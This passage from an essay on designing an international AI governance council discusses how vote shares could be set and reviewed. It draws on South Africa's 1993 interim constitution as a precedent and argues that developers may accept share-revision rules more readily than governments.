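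South Africa combined temporary seats with permanent protection. Its 1993 interim constitution guaranteed cabinet posts to every party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in parliament, but only until 1999. The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, accepted these terms and left the cabinet three years early. By then the parties had agreed on a permanent constitution with a bill of rights and a court to enforce it, so the National Party's supporters didn't have to rely on ministers to protect them. Unlike a state on an AI council, these supporters couldn't simply leave the country whose rules they lived under.

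Founders could also limit how fast a share falls. Suppose reviews took place every three years and none could cut a member's votes by more than a tenth. A country with 30% of the votes, whose computing power justified only 15%, would need seven reviews, or 21 years, to come down to that level. If each review could cut its votes by up to a quarter, it would take three reviews, or nine years. A slower decline gives the country more time to prepare, but 21 years is far too long for AI.

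No rule can make members' shares completely secure and also let the council correct every outdated one. A reasonable compromise would guarantee each member the right to attend, see the evidence and protect its secrets, but set votes by a formula. Companies' shares would need review every year or two because the lead has passed between them so often. Countries' shares could be reviewed less often because their positions have changed much less. The plan to give founding developers seats only until a regulator's membership reaches a set size would fit this arrangement.

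The founders would have to agree on all this before they gave out the first seats, because afterwards the holders would know what they stood to lose. Developers may be easier to persuade than governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each lost the lead more than once, so each has some reason to want a rule that would let it regain a lost seat. The United States has not lost the lead since 2023 and has less reason to expect to need such a rule.
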